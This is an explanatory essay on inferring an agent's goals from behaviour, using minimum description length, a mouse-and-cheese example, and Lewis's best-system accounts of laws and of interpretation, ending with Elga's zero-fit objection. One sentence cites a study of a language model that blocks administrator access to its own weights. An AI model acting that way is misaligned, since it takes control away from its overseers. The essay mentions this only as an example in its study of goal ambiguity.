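# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour: simplicity, fit and the gerrymandering problem

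## Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent wants

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. An agent is anything whose behaviour might serve an end, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The observer sees only the agent's actions, and may want to know its goal in order to predict what it will do somewhere new, to help it, or to judge it. Computer scientists call the automated version inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a program to pursue a given numerical goal.

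Any stretch of behaviour is consistent with many goals. A man who walks to the station every morning may want to get to work, to get exercise, or to make his neighbours think he still has a job. An observer who follows him onto the train can rule out some goals, but others remain. Some of these are absurd, such as wanting to reach the station every day up to today and to avoid it from tomorrow. Nobody believes the man wants that, but it fits everything the observer has seen, so rejecting it requires some standard besides fit with the observed behaviour.

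The choice of standard for inferring goals matters. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) discuss machines that learn what people value by watching them. A machine that infers the wrong goal will pursue it on people's behalf. Decisions about how to house or treat an animal often rest on inferring what it wants from what it chooses. With AI systems, people also dispute whether there are any goals to infer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they look at both the models' internal representations and their dispositions to act.

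### What the observer has to infer

A *policy* is a rule giving what an agent does in each situation. For example, a mouse in a maze might turn towards the smell of cheese at every junction. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by assigning numbers to situations and actions. For a mouse that loves cheese, a turn towards the cheese might count 1 and a turn away 0. A *planner* is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. It need not be rational, since it includes the agent's forgetfulness and bias as well as its foresight. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner p and a reward function R *compatible* with a policy π when applying p to R yields π, written p(R) = π.

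The observer never sees the planner or the reward function, only the policy at best, and usually just a sample of it. Different combinations of planner and reward function can also produce the same behaviour. A mouse that likes cheese and always takes the turn that best serves its goal behaves exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and always takes the turn that serves its goal worst. A hypothesis about a goal therefore has to include at least a rough planner, as in "it wants cheese and chooses correctly nine times in ten".

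### Simplicity, strength and fit

The philosopher David Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true theory best balances simplicity, strength and fit. In *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, Elga (2003) calls a theory simple to the extent that one can state it concisely in a certain canonical language, and strong to the extent that it is informative. A theory's fit is the chance it gives to history going exactly as it did.

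The same standards apply to hypotheses about goals. A hypothesis is simpler the more briefly it can be stated in a given language, stronger the more it implies about what the agent does, including in situations nobody has yet observed, and a better fit the more probable it makes the observed behaviour. These standards trade off against each other. "The mouse wants something" is about as simple as a hypothesis can be, and no turn the mouse takes could count against it, but it implies nothing about the next turn. A list of every turn the mouse took is very informative about the recorded behaviour, but it is far too long to be simple.

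Simplicity and fit have a common unit. The method that Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains to statisticians measures both in bits. Write P(D | H) for the probability of the data D given the hypothesis H. The misfit is then −log₂ P(D | H). Data to which the hypothesis gave probability 1 add no misfit, data with probability 1/2 add one bit, data with probability 1/8 add three. The *description length* of the hypothesis, L(H), is the number of bits in its shortest statement in a chosen language. The method prefers the hypothesis with the lowest total:

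L(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

We can think of the total as the length of a message that would let a stranger reconstruct the data exactly. The message first states the hypothesis, then gives whatever details of the data the hypothesis leaves open. Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, sees this branch of statistics as closely related to Lewis's view of laws, because both look for the best summary of what happened without assuming that some hidden true probability generated the data.

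The total also partly reflects a hypothesis's strength. If a hypothesis leaves the mouse's turns open, the message has to list them one by one, which increases the total. But the total covers only the turns the observer has recorded, so it doesn't reflect what the hypothesis implies about junctions the mouse has not reached.

### A mouse at twenty junctions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse that smells cheese on one side and goes either towards it or away. They attribute a goal to the mouse to the extent that the goal predicts its choices better than assuming it chooses at random. Suppose the mouse passes twenty junctions, each with cheese to the left or right, and turns towards the cheese at all but the seventh and thirteenth. We can compare four hypotheses about this mouse.

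| Hypothesis | Bits to state, beyond "wants cheese" | Misfit in bits | Total | Chance of a turn towards cheese at junction 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate: it wants cheese and chooses correctly 90% of the time | 3.2 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Coin toss: it turns at random | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Exceptions: it wants cheese except at junctions 7 and 13 | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 | 1 |
| Switch: it wants cheese up to junction 20 and shuns it afterwards, with the same 90% reliability | about 8.5 | 9.4 | about 18 | 0.1 |

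Under the error-rate hypothesis, each correct turn has probability 0.9 and each wrong turn has probability 0.1. With 18 correct turns and 2 wrong ones, the misfit is 18 × log₂(1/0.9) + 2 × log₂(10) ≈ 2.74 + 6.64 ≈ 9.4 bits. The observer must also state the rate, and choosing it from the nine values 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. Under the coin-toss hypothesis, every turn has probability 1/2 and adds one bit to the misfit.

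The 12.5 bits don't include the bits needed to specify "wants cheese", which the coin-toss hypothesis does without. If cheese is one of a hundred things a mouse might want, naming it takes another 6.6 bits, which nearly closes the gap between 12.5 and 20. Twenty turns are weak evidence of any goal. Over a hundred junctions with the same share of errors, the gap would be about 50 bits, and the bits needed to name the goal would hardly matter.

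The exceptions hypothesis gives the whole record probability 1, so it has no misfit, and its total is just the number of bits needed to state it. There are 190 ways to pick two junctions out of twenty, so specifying the pair takes log₂ 190, or about 7.6 bits. The number of exceptions could have been anything from 0 to 20, so specifying that takes another log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. The total is 12.0 bits, half a bit less than the total for the error-rate hypothesis.

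A difference of half a bit is too small to decide between the hypotheses. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), which discusses such two-part descriptions, notes that the precision chosen for a hypothesis's numbers affects the balance. Here, with only three rates available (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), the error-rate hypothesis totals 11.0 bits, less than the 12.0 bits for the list of exceptions; with rates in steps of a hundredth, it totals 16.0. An observer can avoid choosing a precision by averaging the probability of the record over all rates between 0 and 1, a method Grünwald also describes. The average is 1/3,990, or 12.0 bits, which exactly matches the list's log₂(21 × 190) bits. They match because averaging over all rates makes every number of errors equally probable, and every arrangement of that number equally probable, which is how the list encodes them. Adding simplicity and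 fit together therefore cannot distinguish a mouse that makes errors from one that makes none but has two odd exceptions to its goal.

New junctions can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the mouse really errs one time in ten, it has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in the next twenty junctions, and the exceptions hypothesis gave every such mistake probability zero. Its defender may then add the new mistakes to the list. If there are two more, the record shows four errors in forty junctions, and the longer list takes 21.8 bits, against 21.9 for the error-rate hypothesis, so the two are again nearly equal. However long the observer watches, someone who rewrites the list after each mistake can match the error-rate hypothesis on the finished record, but every mistake on it will have been one that their list at the time ruled out. Grünwald compares this to fitting curves. A polynomial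 of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points, but it typically misses the next batch of points by a wide margin.

A *gerrymandered* hypothesis is tailored to the record in this way, with listed exceptions or arbitrary boundaries, so that it fits well without explaining anything. Exceptions are harmless in themselves. If junctions 7 and 13 both smelled of cat, then "it wants cheese but avoids cats" would cover the same two turns and, unlike the bare list, would also imply how the agent will act at the next junction that smells of cat.

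Some rival goals are ordinary and still fit the behaviour equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it wants to eat now or claim the cheese for later. They find it just as hard to specify the goal of a language model that blocks administrator access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure. That conclusion seems too strong, because an experimenter can swap the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand and see what changes. But they are right that there is no natural point at which to stop refining the goal, and twenty turns in one maze provide evidence about very few of the possible refinements.

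### The mouse that changes at junction 21

The switch hypothesis is harder to rule out than the list of exceptions. Up to junction 20 it gives every turn the same probability as the error-rate hypothesis does, so its misfit is also 9.4 bits. After junction 20 the two hypotheses make opposite predictions. The switch hypothesis is also strong, since it gives a definite probability for every future turn. Its only disadvantage is its extra length. Naming one junction out of twenty as the point of change takes about 4.3 bits, and stating that there is a change takes about one more.

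The observer can wait for the next junction. One turn towards the cheese is nine times as probable on the error-rate hypothesis as on the switch hypothesis, and a few more would effectively rule out a switch after junction 20, but they would be no evidence against a switch after junction 25. However long the record gets, some version of the switch hypothesis puts the change just after the last recorded junction, and naming a later junction makes the hypothesis only very slightly more complex.

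So the choice between the hypotheses depends on about five bits of extra length. Grünwald defends the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy, not as a belief that the world is simple. With little data, simple hypotheses tend to predict better than elaborate ones fitted to the same data. This is a good argument against the list of exceptions. But it applies to future data "coming from the same source", and the dispute is about whether the mouse after junction 20 is the same source in the relevant sense.

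The five bits also depend on the language. In a language where "queese" means cheese at any junction up to the twentieth and the absence of cheese at any later one, "it wants queese" is as short as "it wants cheese" is in English. If that language has no word for cheese, its speakers must describe an ordinary cheese-loving mouse as one that wants queese up to junction 20 and avoids it afterwards, so the extra bits count against the ordinary goal. Schwarz gives the general method, which goes back to Lewis. A theory with 147 long and unrelated principles can be shortened to "everything is F" if F is defined as true of a thing just when that thing exists in a world where all 147 hold.

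A theorem shows that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed constant. This suggests that the choice of language should stop mattering over a long record. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that one could pick a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for a favoured hypothesis. A long record also outweighs the constant only if the rival hypotheses differ in fit. In the mouse's case, wanting cheese and wanting queese fit every record that stops at junction 20 equally well.

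Grünwald adds the rule that an observer must fix the code before seeing the data, because afterwards one can always devise a code that compresses the actual record into a single symbol. The rule stops an observer from inventing a short name for "junctions 7 and 13" once the mouse has erred there. It doesn't exclude "queese", because an observer could have adopted that word before the mouse moved. Excluding it requires a reason to prefer some vocabularies to others. Lewis's reason was that the basic words of the language must stand for fundamental properties.

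## Lewis's best-system theories of laws and of minds, 1973 to 1994

The demand for fundamental properties addresses a problem in Lewis's theory of laws, first published in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. The theory distinguishes laws of nature from accidental regularities. Perhaps no lump of gold in the universe is a mile across, and no lump of uranium-235 is either. Only the uranium regularity looks like a law, because a mass of that size would explode. The two statements have the same form, so their form can't explain the difference. On Lewis's view, the uranium regularity is a law because it follows from the nuclear physics that the best overall theory of the world would contain.

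Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, compares deductive systems by their simplicity and strength. A deductive system is a set of true statements together with everything that follows from them. Its simplicity depends on how short its axioms are. Sider, in *Accept no substitutes*, gives an extreme example of each virtue. "Everything is self-identical" is very simple but contains no information about our world in particular. A list of the value of every physical field at every point of space and time leaves nothing out but is far too long to be simple. The best system has as much of each virtue as it can without losing too much of the other. It may contain particular facts, perhaps some about the Big Bang, but only its regularities are laws. If several systems tie for best, the laws are the regularities they all share.

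Strength is hard to define. Sider reports that Lewis measured it by the possibilities a system excludes, so that a system is stronger if it is true in fewer possible worlds. Schwarz objects that "all Fs are G" excludes the same possibilities whichever world we consider, yet is far more informative about a world full of Fs than about a world with hardly any. Scientists also care which information a theory contains. They value equations that predict a system's later states from its present state much more than a description of its state at one moment. Similarly, an observer of the mouse wants a rule that predicts the turn from the position of the cheese, and gains little from a hypothesis that merely adds where the cheese was.

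### Fit, for laws about chance

In the original contest every statement in every competing system had to be true. Laws about chance don't fit that rule. If a radium atom has a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years, it doesn't follow that exactly half of all radium atoms decay in that time, so nobody can check the statement by counting atoms. Lewis sketched a solution in 1986 and worked it out in 1994, in *Humean Supervenience Debugged*. As Schwarz explains it, the probabilities enter the contest without any meaning of their own. Each system earns a score for its fit with the actual history, which then trades off against simplicity and strength. The real chances are the probabilities in whichever system wins. (For infinite histories this measure breaks down, as Elga argued in 2004.)

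Schwarz illustrates the trade-off with a tiny world of ten coin tosses, 0111000011. A theory on which every toss has an even chance gives this history a probability of 1/1,024. A theory on which 1 has a chance of 9/10 gives it about six in a million. A theory on which each toss has a 2/3 chance of matching the one before gives it the highest probability, about 1 in 460, but is more complicated. Measured in bits, as in the mouse example, the misfits are 10, 17.4 and 8.8. The matching theory therefore fits better than the even-chance theory by 1.2 bits. But picking out the number 2/3 from just three candidates would take 1.6 bits, so the even-chance theory does better overall.

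Lewis did not add bits of length to bits of misfit, and doing so here would give an awkward result for his theory. A bare list of the ten outcomes is ten bits long and has no misfit, so it nearly ties with the even-chance theory. A list of a thousand tosses would nearly tie too. For "the chance is 1/2" to be a law of such a world, a bit of length must count for more than a bit of misfit, but Lewis did not specify their relative weights.

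### A one-line theory of everything

The trick of shortening any theory to "everything is F" is a more serious problem for this contest than for an ordinary comparison of theories. Lewis points out that F can be defined to express the complete truth about our world. The single axiom "everything is F" is then true, about as simple as an axiom can be, and as strong as possible, since it holds only in worlds exactly like ours. Simplicity and strength no longer have to be traded off, so this system wins. It implies every truth, which makes every regularity a law, including the one about lumps of gold.

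Banning suspiciously short axioms would not help, as Sider shows with an argument from mathematical logic. We can keep the axioms of any respectable system, of the kind physicists write down, and change what the words stand for. If the axioms could be true of some collection with as many members as our world has objects, we can assign properties to the words so that the axioms come out true here. If the number of objects doesn't by itself guarantee the axioms, we can also choose what the words stand for in every other world so that the axioms come out false there. Nearly any serious theory meets both conditions. The reinterpreted system has the same syntax as the original, so it is equally simple, but it is true only in our world, so it is stronger. The original system can therefore never win if we are free to choose what the words stand for.

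Lewis requires that the basic words in a system's axioms stand only for perfectly natural properties, which rules out F. He counts any class of possible things as a property, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Only a small minority of these properties are *natural*. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Mass and charge are plausible examples of perfectly natural properties, while being metallic is natural to a lesser degree. Lewis admits that his requirement doesn't settle what makes one formulation simpler than another, but he thinks it makes an insoluble problem merely difficult.

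Critics complain that nobody can tell which properties are the natural ones. Physicists might do everything right and still settle on regularities that are simple in their own vocabulary but not in the fundamental one. Sider replies that anyone who believes in a world independent of our evidence must already accept that ideal scientists could be wrong. He adds that "natural property" is just Lewis's account of what physicists look for when they look for fundamental quantities. The reply seems right about physics, but it is less reassuring for someone observing mice, because no science investigates which of the things an animal might want are the natural ones.

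### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body does, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. We don't yet know anything about what he believes, wants or means, and the problem is how the physical facts determine this. The all-knowing interpreter is a device for asking what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another. No real observer has such data, and Lewis emphasises that he isn't describing the practical task of getting to know someone.

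The interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in Karl's, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Six principles constrain the answer, and two of them concern goals directly. Under the *Rationalization Principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis makes this precise with decision theory, where Karl's action at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of all those open to him, calculated from his own beliefs and desires. Behaviour here means bare bodily movement, so the data include the path Karl's fingers trace, but describing that movement as signing a cheque is already an interpretation.

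Under the *Principle of Charity*, we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's different life over a crude one that would give him our own opinions wherever possible. There should be a single way of learning from evidence that would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's from his. There should also be a single set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs and roughly Karl's given his. If people have deceived Karl all his life, it is charitable to credit him with false beliefs. The "roughly" leaves room for the effects of upbringing, such as a taste for raw eel.

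The other four principles deal with language:

- *Truthfulness*: Karl and the people he talks to should mostly try to speak truly, and expect this of each other, given what the interpreter takes their sentences to mean.
- *Generativity*: the meanings should follow from a finite set of rules, preferably uniform and simple ones.
- *Manifestation*: what Karl is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes.
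- *The Triangle Principle*: his attitudes should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis favours working out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using only Rationalization and Charity, and then working out what his words mean. The first step treats Karl's speech as just more behaviour for his beliefs and desires to explain, so some of the method would also work for an animal that doesn't speak. Lewis allows for this in *Reduction of Mind* (1994). He holds that our everyday understanding of one another amounts to a theory, folk psychology, which defines belief and desire by their typical causes and effects. He thinks that some animals presumably have states that play at least some of these causal roles, and that space aliens and "artificial intelligences" might too.

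The Rationalization Principle excludes one of the rivals from the mouse example. A mouse that hates cheese and always takes the turn that serves its goal worst does not have good reasons for its turns, so we can't attribute that hatred to it on the basis of its behaviour. In effect, the principle fixes the planner in advance as more or less rational. But Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) collects passages in which Lewis insists that ordinary people fall well short of the decision-theoretic ideal, and that folk psychology is a theory of near-enough rationality. An interpreter who allows for mistakes has to decide which of Karl's actions are mistakes, and the principle alone doesn't settle that.

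### Why rational behaviour leaves perverse desires standing

In 1983 Lewis argued that rationalization could not do the whole job even for a perfectly rational Karl. His argument uses a simplified model. A function C gives the probability Karl assigns to each possible world before any evidence comes in, and a function V gives the value he places on each world. After evidence E, the value to him of an action B is

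Σ C(w)V(w) / Σ C(w)

where both sums run over the worlds w in which E and B hold. An interpretation *fits* if, whatever evidence Karl received, he would then do something with the highest value by this formula.

Suppose Karl gives money every month to a distant famine charity and never hears what becomes of it. In one world the money feeds people. In another, someone burns it. The two worlds are alike in everything Karl ever sees and does. Give the worlds values of 10 and 0, let keeping the money be worth 5, and compare two interpretations:

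| Interpretation | The money feeds people | Someone burns the money | Value of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value 0 | 9 |
| Swapped | probability 0.1, value 0 | probability 0.9, value 10 | 9 |

Giving makes sense for Karl on either interpretation, but on the swapped one he thinks someone is probably burning the money and wants them to. Such swaps work in general because when two worlds match in all of Karl's evidence and behaviour, any sum that includes one of them also includes the other. Exchanging their numbers therefore changes none of the sums, and so none of his actions. With enough exchanges, an interpreter can turn any reasonable interpretation into a perverse one that fits exactly as well.

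Showing Karl a film of the fire would not settle which interpretation is right. The worlds in which he sees the film form a separate group, and the swapped interpretation can leave their numbers unchanged. It then predicts, like the ordinary one, that he would be horrified and stop giving. Under the swapped interpretation, Karl wants the money to burn without his ever finding out. This problem is worse than the one about the mouse that changes at junction 21, where an observer could wait and see. Lewis's interpreter already knows how Karl would respond to any evidence and still can't choose. Lewis granted that his model left out a great deal, including intentions and changes in basic values, but conjectured that even with these added, fit alone would not settle the choice. Philosophers have taken arguments of this kind much further since 2016.

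### What charity excludes, and what naturalness excludes

Lewis concludes that the interpreter needs principles about the content of beliefs and desires as well as about their effects. He returns to charity, in the version that asks what attitudes would be reasonable for someone who has lived Karl's life, and adds naturalness. A thing is *grue* if it is green and first examined before some date, or blue and not examined by then. The interpreter should presume that people expect emeralds to be green rather than grue, and that a person wants a long life, rather than a long life if born on any day but Monday and a life of an even number of weeks if born on a Monday.

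Lewis's fullest example comes from Saul Kripke, who drew it from Wittgenstein. The puzzle is why we think a student doing sums means to add and not to "quadd". Quadding gives the same results as adding for small numbers but always gives 5 once a number exceeds some bound. The student's dispositions may not decide it, since the student might give up when faced with enormous numbers. Lewis answers that all cases of adding resemble one another, while cases of quadding fall into two unlike groups, so quadding is "worse by a disjunction". The student therefore adds by default, and could intend to quadd only by doing or thinking something that makes the ordinary interpretation fit badly.

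The same reasoning applies to "queese". Cheese is far from perfectly natural, and defining it in terms of mass and charge would take an extremely long definition. But a definition of queese in those terms would contain the whole definition of cheese, plus a clause about junction 20. The difference in length no longer depends on whether the observer speaks English or the queese language. Sider warns that Lewis's account of degrees of naturalness is questionable for properties outside physics, though cases where one definition contains the other are among the most favourable for it. It would be much harder to compare the naturalness of cheese with that of fat or the relief of hunger.

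Someone who speaks the queese language might object that "natural" is only another word, and that in their language it applies to queese. Hilary Putnam made this kind of objection to any constraint on what words refer to, arguing that the constraint is just more theory and needs interpreting like the rest. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, endorses Lewis's reply that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make the words stating it true on some reading. But Stalnaker doubts that the constraint carries over smoothly from language to thought. A language has predicates, and we can require each of them to stand for something natural. C and V assign numbers to whole worlds and contain no predicates, so an interpreter must first say which features of a world make V high.

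Naturalness can't exclude every strange goal. One example, from Elizabeth Anscombe, is wanting a saucer of mud. Lewis doesn't use it in his 1983 argument, but in his 1994 essay, in a passage Elliott quotes, he writes that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". He distinguishes limits on what anyone can want for its own sake from limits on which hypotheses people find plausible before they have evidence, and from a ban on gerrymandered contents. Mud falls under the limit on basic desires. "He wants a saucer of mud" is no longer than "he wants a saucer of milk", and mud is about as natural a stuff as milk. The same is true of wanting money to burn. If such desires fit the behaviour, they can be excluded only because they make no sense as basic desires for a human being.

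Commentators disagree about how much naturalness matters here. Elliott regards it as one factor among several, inessential to Lewis's view and mostly a distraction, and reads the principles about content mainly as a way to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Lewis wrote in 1983 that we have no idea how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally eligible. They can both be right, because naturalness is needed to rule out gerrymandered contents such as grue and queese but doesn't by itself rule out a desire for mud.

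### The two theories side by side

Lewis himself drew the parallel between laws and minds. At the end of the 1983 paper, he says that to be a law is to belong to an ideally high-scoring system, and to be the content of someone's thought is to be assigned by a high-scoring interpretation. In both cases, naturalness is part of what earns the high score. He had also moved closer to a contest between whole schemes of interpretation in a postscript to the paper on Karl (Lewis 1983, in *Philosophical Papers*). Each scheme assigns attitudes to physical states across all members of a kind, and the one that best conforms to the principles overall is "ipso facto correct".

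| | Laws of nature | Beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole history of the world | The physical facts about Karl and his kind, including what they would do in other circumstances |
| Competitors | Deductive systems | Schemes that assign attitudes to physical states |
| Strength | The possibilities a system excludes | No separate score, but a scheme must cover the whole kind in all its states |
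| Simplicity | Short axioms in terms for perfectly natural properties | No score for the length of an attribution, but a presumption in favour of fairly natural contents |
| Fit | The probability a system gives to the actual history | Whether the attitudes make sense of behaviour, given any evidence |
| Truth | A condition of entry, except for statements of chance | Attitudes belong to Karl because the best scheme assigns them to him |
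| Charity | No counterpart | Attitudes should be reasonable for someone with Karl's life |

Scoring "the mouse wants cheese" for strength, simplicity and fit is therefore a later reconstruction, which applies the standards from the column about laws to the subject of the column about minds. Fit for laws is a probability and comes in degrees, whereas in the 1983 model of Karl it is all-or-nothing, and a single irrational act would rule it out. Charity has no counterpart among the three standards, so anyone who applies only those three to goals leaves out the principle Lewis relied on to exclude mud.

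The data also differ, since the record of history contains only what happens, while the facts about Karl include what he would do. Lewis's interpreter already knows which way the mouse would turn at junction 21, so the switch hypothesis poses no problem of interpretation. Naturalness is needed only where dispositions don't settle the matter, for instance to exclude a switch at a junction so distant that no mouse could live to reach it. So naturalness, as Lewis used it for minds, doesn't justify a prediction. He said explicitly that the presumption is part of what it is to have a desire with a certain content, not a psychological discovery or a daring guess about people. If the mouse shunned cheese from tomorrow on, Lewis would have to attribute something else to it. An observer who has seen only twenty turns still needs a reason to expect the twenty-first to be like them.

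The postscript also lets the observer use evidence from other mice. Lewis's example is a mass-produced calculator. In a normal machine, a certain hardware state means that a certain number is in register 17. A defective machine can be in the same state, and have the same number in the register, even if the state no longer has its usual effects there. Similarly, what a state of this mouse amounts to depends on what that state does in mice generally. If mice in that state usually go for the cheese, the turns at junctions 7 and 13 are errors, and the observer need not attribute a desire with two exceptions. The method needs a kind to which the individual clearly belongs, and Lewis conceded that the choice between broader and narrower kinds may leave some attitudes indeterminate.

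### Whose standards?

If laws are whatever belongs to the simplest strong system, they seem to depend on what we find simple, just as Karl's desires seem to depend on what makes sense to us if they are whatever makes best sense of him. Schwarz, in *The Relativity of Best Systems* (2004), points out that both theories invite this worry and that it is hard to state for either. Lewis could define "simple" as "simple by the standards we actually use". Then "if we had different views about simplicity, the laws would be different" is false, because our actual standards would still apply in the imagined case. By 1994 Lewis thought this remedy was merely cosmetic and called the source of the standards the worst problem for his theory of laws.

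He seems to have been untroubled about minds. In the 1974 paper he raised the objection that charity relies on our own opinion of what Karl ought to believe and want, and asked in reply whether we should rely on an opinion we don't hold. Schwarz suggests this is because "belief" and "desire" plausibly get their meaning from our folk psychology, so creatures with a different psychology who denied that Karl believes snow is white would just mean something else by "believes". It is less clear that creatures with a different taste in theories would mean something else by "law of nature". The explanation is plausible for Karl, who is one of us, but less reassuring for a mouse or a computer program, because folk psychology developed through people observing people and may not settle what such a thing could reasonably want.

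Lewis accepted that standards for the best system of laws may vary from person to person, but only within reason. He hoped that nature is kind, so that one system is far enough ahead of its rivals to win on any reasonable standard. A commenter under Schwarz's post, apparently Schwarz, finds this rather unsatisfactory. Sider takes the hope more seriously because he sees the problem differently, as a lack of objectivity. It is the kind we would find if each subculture in Brooklyn used "cool song" for a different property of sounds. Each group would be talking about something real, but the same sentence would be true when one group said it and false when another did. If all admissible standards pick out the same laws, sentences about laws don't vary in this way, so Lewis's hope, if true, solves the problem.

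The account then depends on which standards are admissible. Sider excludes those of communities that use the word "law" for something unrelated, such as jokes. He also excludes gerrymandered standards, because he considers them much less natural than other standards. One example is a standard that behaves normally except that it ranks a complete list of field values as the best possible system. Naturalness therefore constrains both the vocabulary of the theories and the standards that rank them. Sider accepts that the boundary between admissible and inadmissible standards may not be objective, but holds that objectivity about laws doesn't require it to be.

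For goals the hope is sometimes reasonable. After a hundred junctions, "it wants cheese, with some errors" beats "it turns at random" by about 50 bits, and no sensible change in the standards would reverse that. But the margin between cheese and queese is about five bits however long the record grows, and there may be no margin at all between an error rate and a list of errors. In these cases the choice of standard decides the winner. In 1974 Lewis declared that if anyone proved that two conflicting interpretations of Karl satisfied every known constraint perfectly, this would prove only that we had not yet found all the constraints. In his 1983 postscript he instead accepted that where the best interpretations conflict, what Karl wants is to that extent indeterminate, and we may credit him with only the attitudes on which they agree.

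## Elga's objection to fit and the replies, from 2004

Lewis's three standards for laws are simplicity, strength and fit, which is the probability that a theory gives to the actual history. In 2004 Elga argued that when histories are infinite, this probability is zero for a great many theories, good and bad alike. Fit otherwise looks like the least troublesome standard because it is a number, while simplicity depends on a choice of language and strength is hard to define.

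Elga begins with a finite world, where fit works as intended. Suppose a world's history consists of 100 coin tosses, and ten of them, scattered irregularly, land heads. One theory treats the tosses as independent, each with a 1/10 chance of heads. It gives the actual sequence a probability of (1/10)^10 × (9/10)^90, or about 2^−46.9. A rival theory with an even chance on every toss gives it 2^−100. The two are about equally simple and informative, so the choice depends on fit, and the first fits better by a factor of about 10^16. Lewis should welcome this result, because he thinks the pattern of outcomes determines the chances.

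Now suppose the tosses go on for ever, with the share of heads settling down to 1/10. The complete sequence of outcomes, E, implies the outcomes of the first n tosses, Eₙ, so E can't be more probable than Eₙ. On the even-chance theory Eₙ has probability 2^−n, which eventually falls below any positive number, so E must have probability zero. On the 1/10 theory no outcome has a probability above 9/10, so Eₙ has a probability of at most (9/10)^n, and E again has probability zero. Elga learned of this from Ned Hall, and Nick Bostrom noticed it independently. The zeros don't refute either theory, since both theories give every infinite sequence probability zero and one of those sequences had to happen. But they do mean that fit can't rank the two theories.

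Schwarz points out that this *zero-fit problem* also arises in a finite history when a single event has infinitely many possible outcomes. Physicists describe radioactive decay with a continuous distribution over times, which gives zero probability to an atom's decaying at any exact moment. A history that contains one such decay therefore has a fit of zero.

### Infinitesimal chances

Lewis took the chance of an exact outcome to be infinitesimal. "Zero chance is no chance, and nothing with zero chance ever happens", he wrote. An *infinitesimal* is a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, traces the idea from Leibniz's calculus to the 1960s, when Abraham Robinson gave it a consistent foundation in an enlarged number system, the hyperreals. If theories may use hyperreal chances, we can require each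 theory to give a positive chance to every outcome it allows, so that none has a fit of zero.

Elga replies that there are far too many theories of this kind. His argument rests on a theorem adapted from a proof by Vann McGee. Let P be any ordinary probability function that gives each history probability zero, and let α be any positive infinitesimal. Then there is a hyperreal function P⁺ that stays within an infinitesimal of P and gives every history a probability greater than α. There is also a hyperreal function P⁻ that stays within an infinitesimal of P but gives every history a probability smaller than α.

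The proof mixes probability functions, giving almost all the weight to the ordinary chances. An infinitesimal share ε goes to a function covering outcomes that the ordinary chances leave at zero, a share ε² goes to another function covering some of what remains, and so on. No event's probability changes by more than an infinitesimal, but the probability of a single history comes entirely from the infinitesimal shares, so it depends on the size of ε we choose. This method works for any finite list of events. A result from mathematical logic then guarantees that some function works for all events at once, without producing an example.

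The theorem can be applied with the same α to both theories of the infinite sequence in which a tenth of the tosses land heads. If we take the P⁺ version of the even-chance theory and the P⁻ version of the 1/10 theory, the even-chance theory fits the history better, even though the 1/10 theory has the right chances.

In a footnote, Elga rejects simplicity as a solution to this problem. We have no reason to expect the P⁻ version of the good theory to be simpler than the P⁺ version of the bad one, because the proof doesn't construct either function.

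Elga doesn't use the word "gerrymandered", and it doesn't quite describe the functions in his theorem. A gerrymandered hypothesis is tailored to the record, whereas P⁺ gives *every* history more than α and would have fitted just as well if the coin had landed differently. It is also easy to build a tailored version by moving an infinitesimal share of the even-chance theory's probability onto the actual history. But if that infinite history has no description shorter than a full list of its outcomes, stating the tailored version requires the list, and simplicity would exclude it.

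The theorem shows that once theories may use any infinitesimals, a system with badly wrong chances can fit better than one with the right chances. The same freedom can also make the right system fit better than the wrong one, so fit no longer measures how well a system's chances agree with what happened, though it isn't biased towards bad systems. Whether a bad system could also be the best overall depends on simplicity, and Elga's footnote doesn't settle that question. Lewis's systems consist of sentences, so a probability function that no sentence picks out can't be part of a candidate system. This restriction is of limited help, because it excludes the hyperreal versions of both the good theory and the bad one, unless someone can say how to construct the good theory's version.

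### Herzberg's reply

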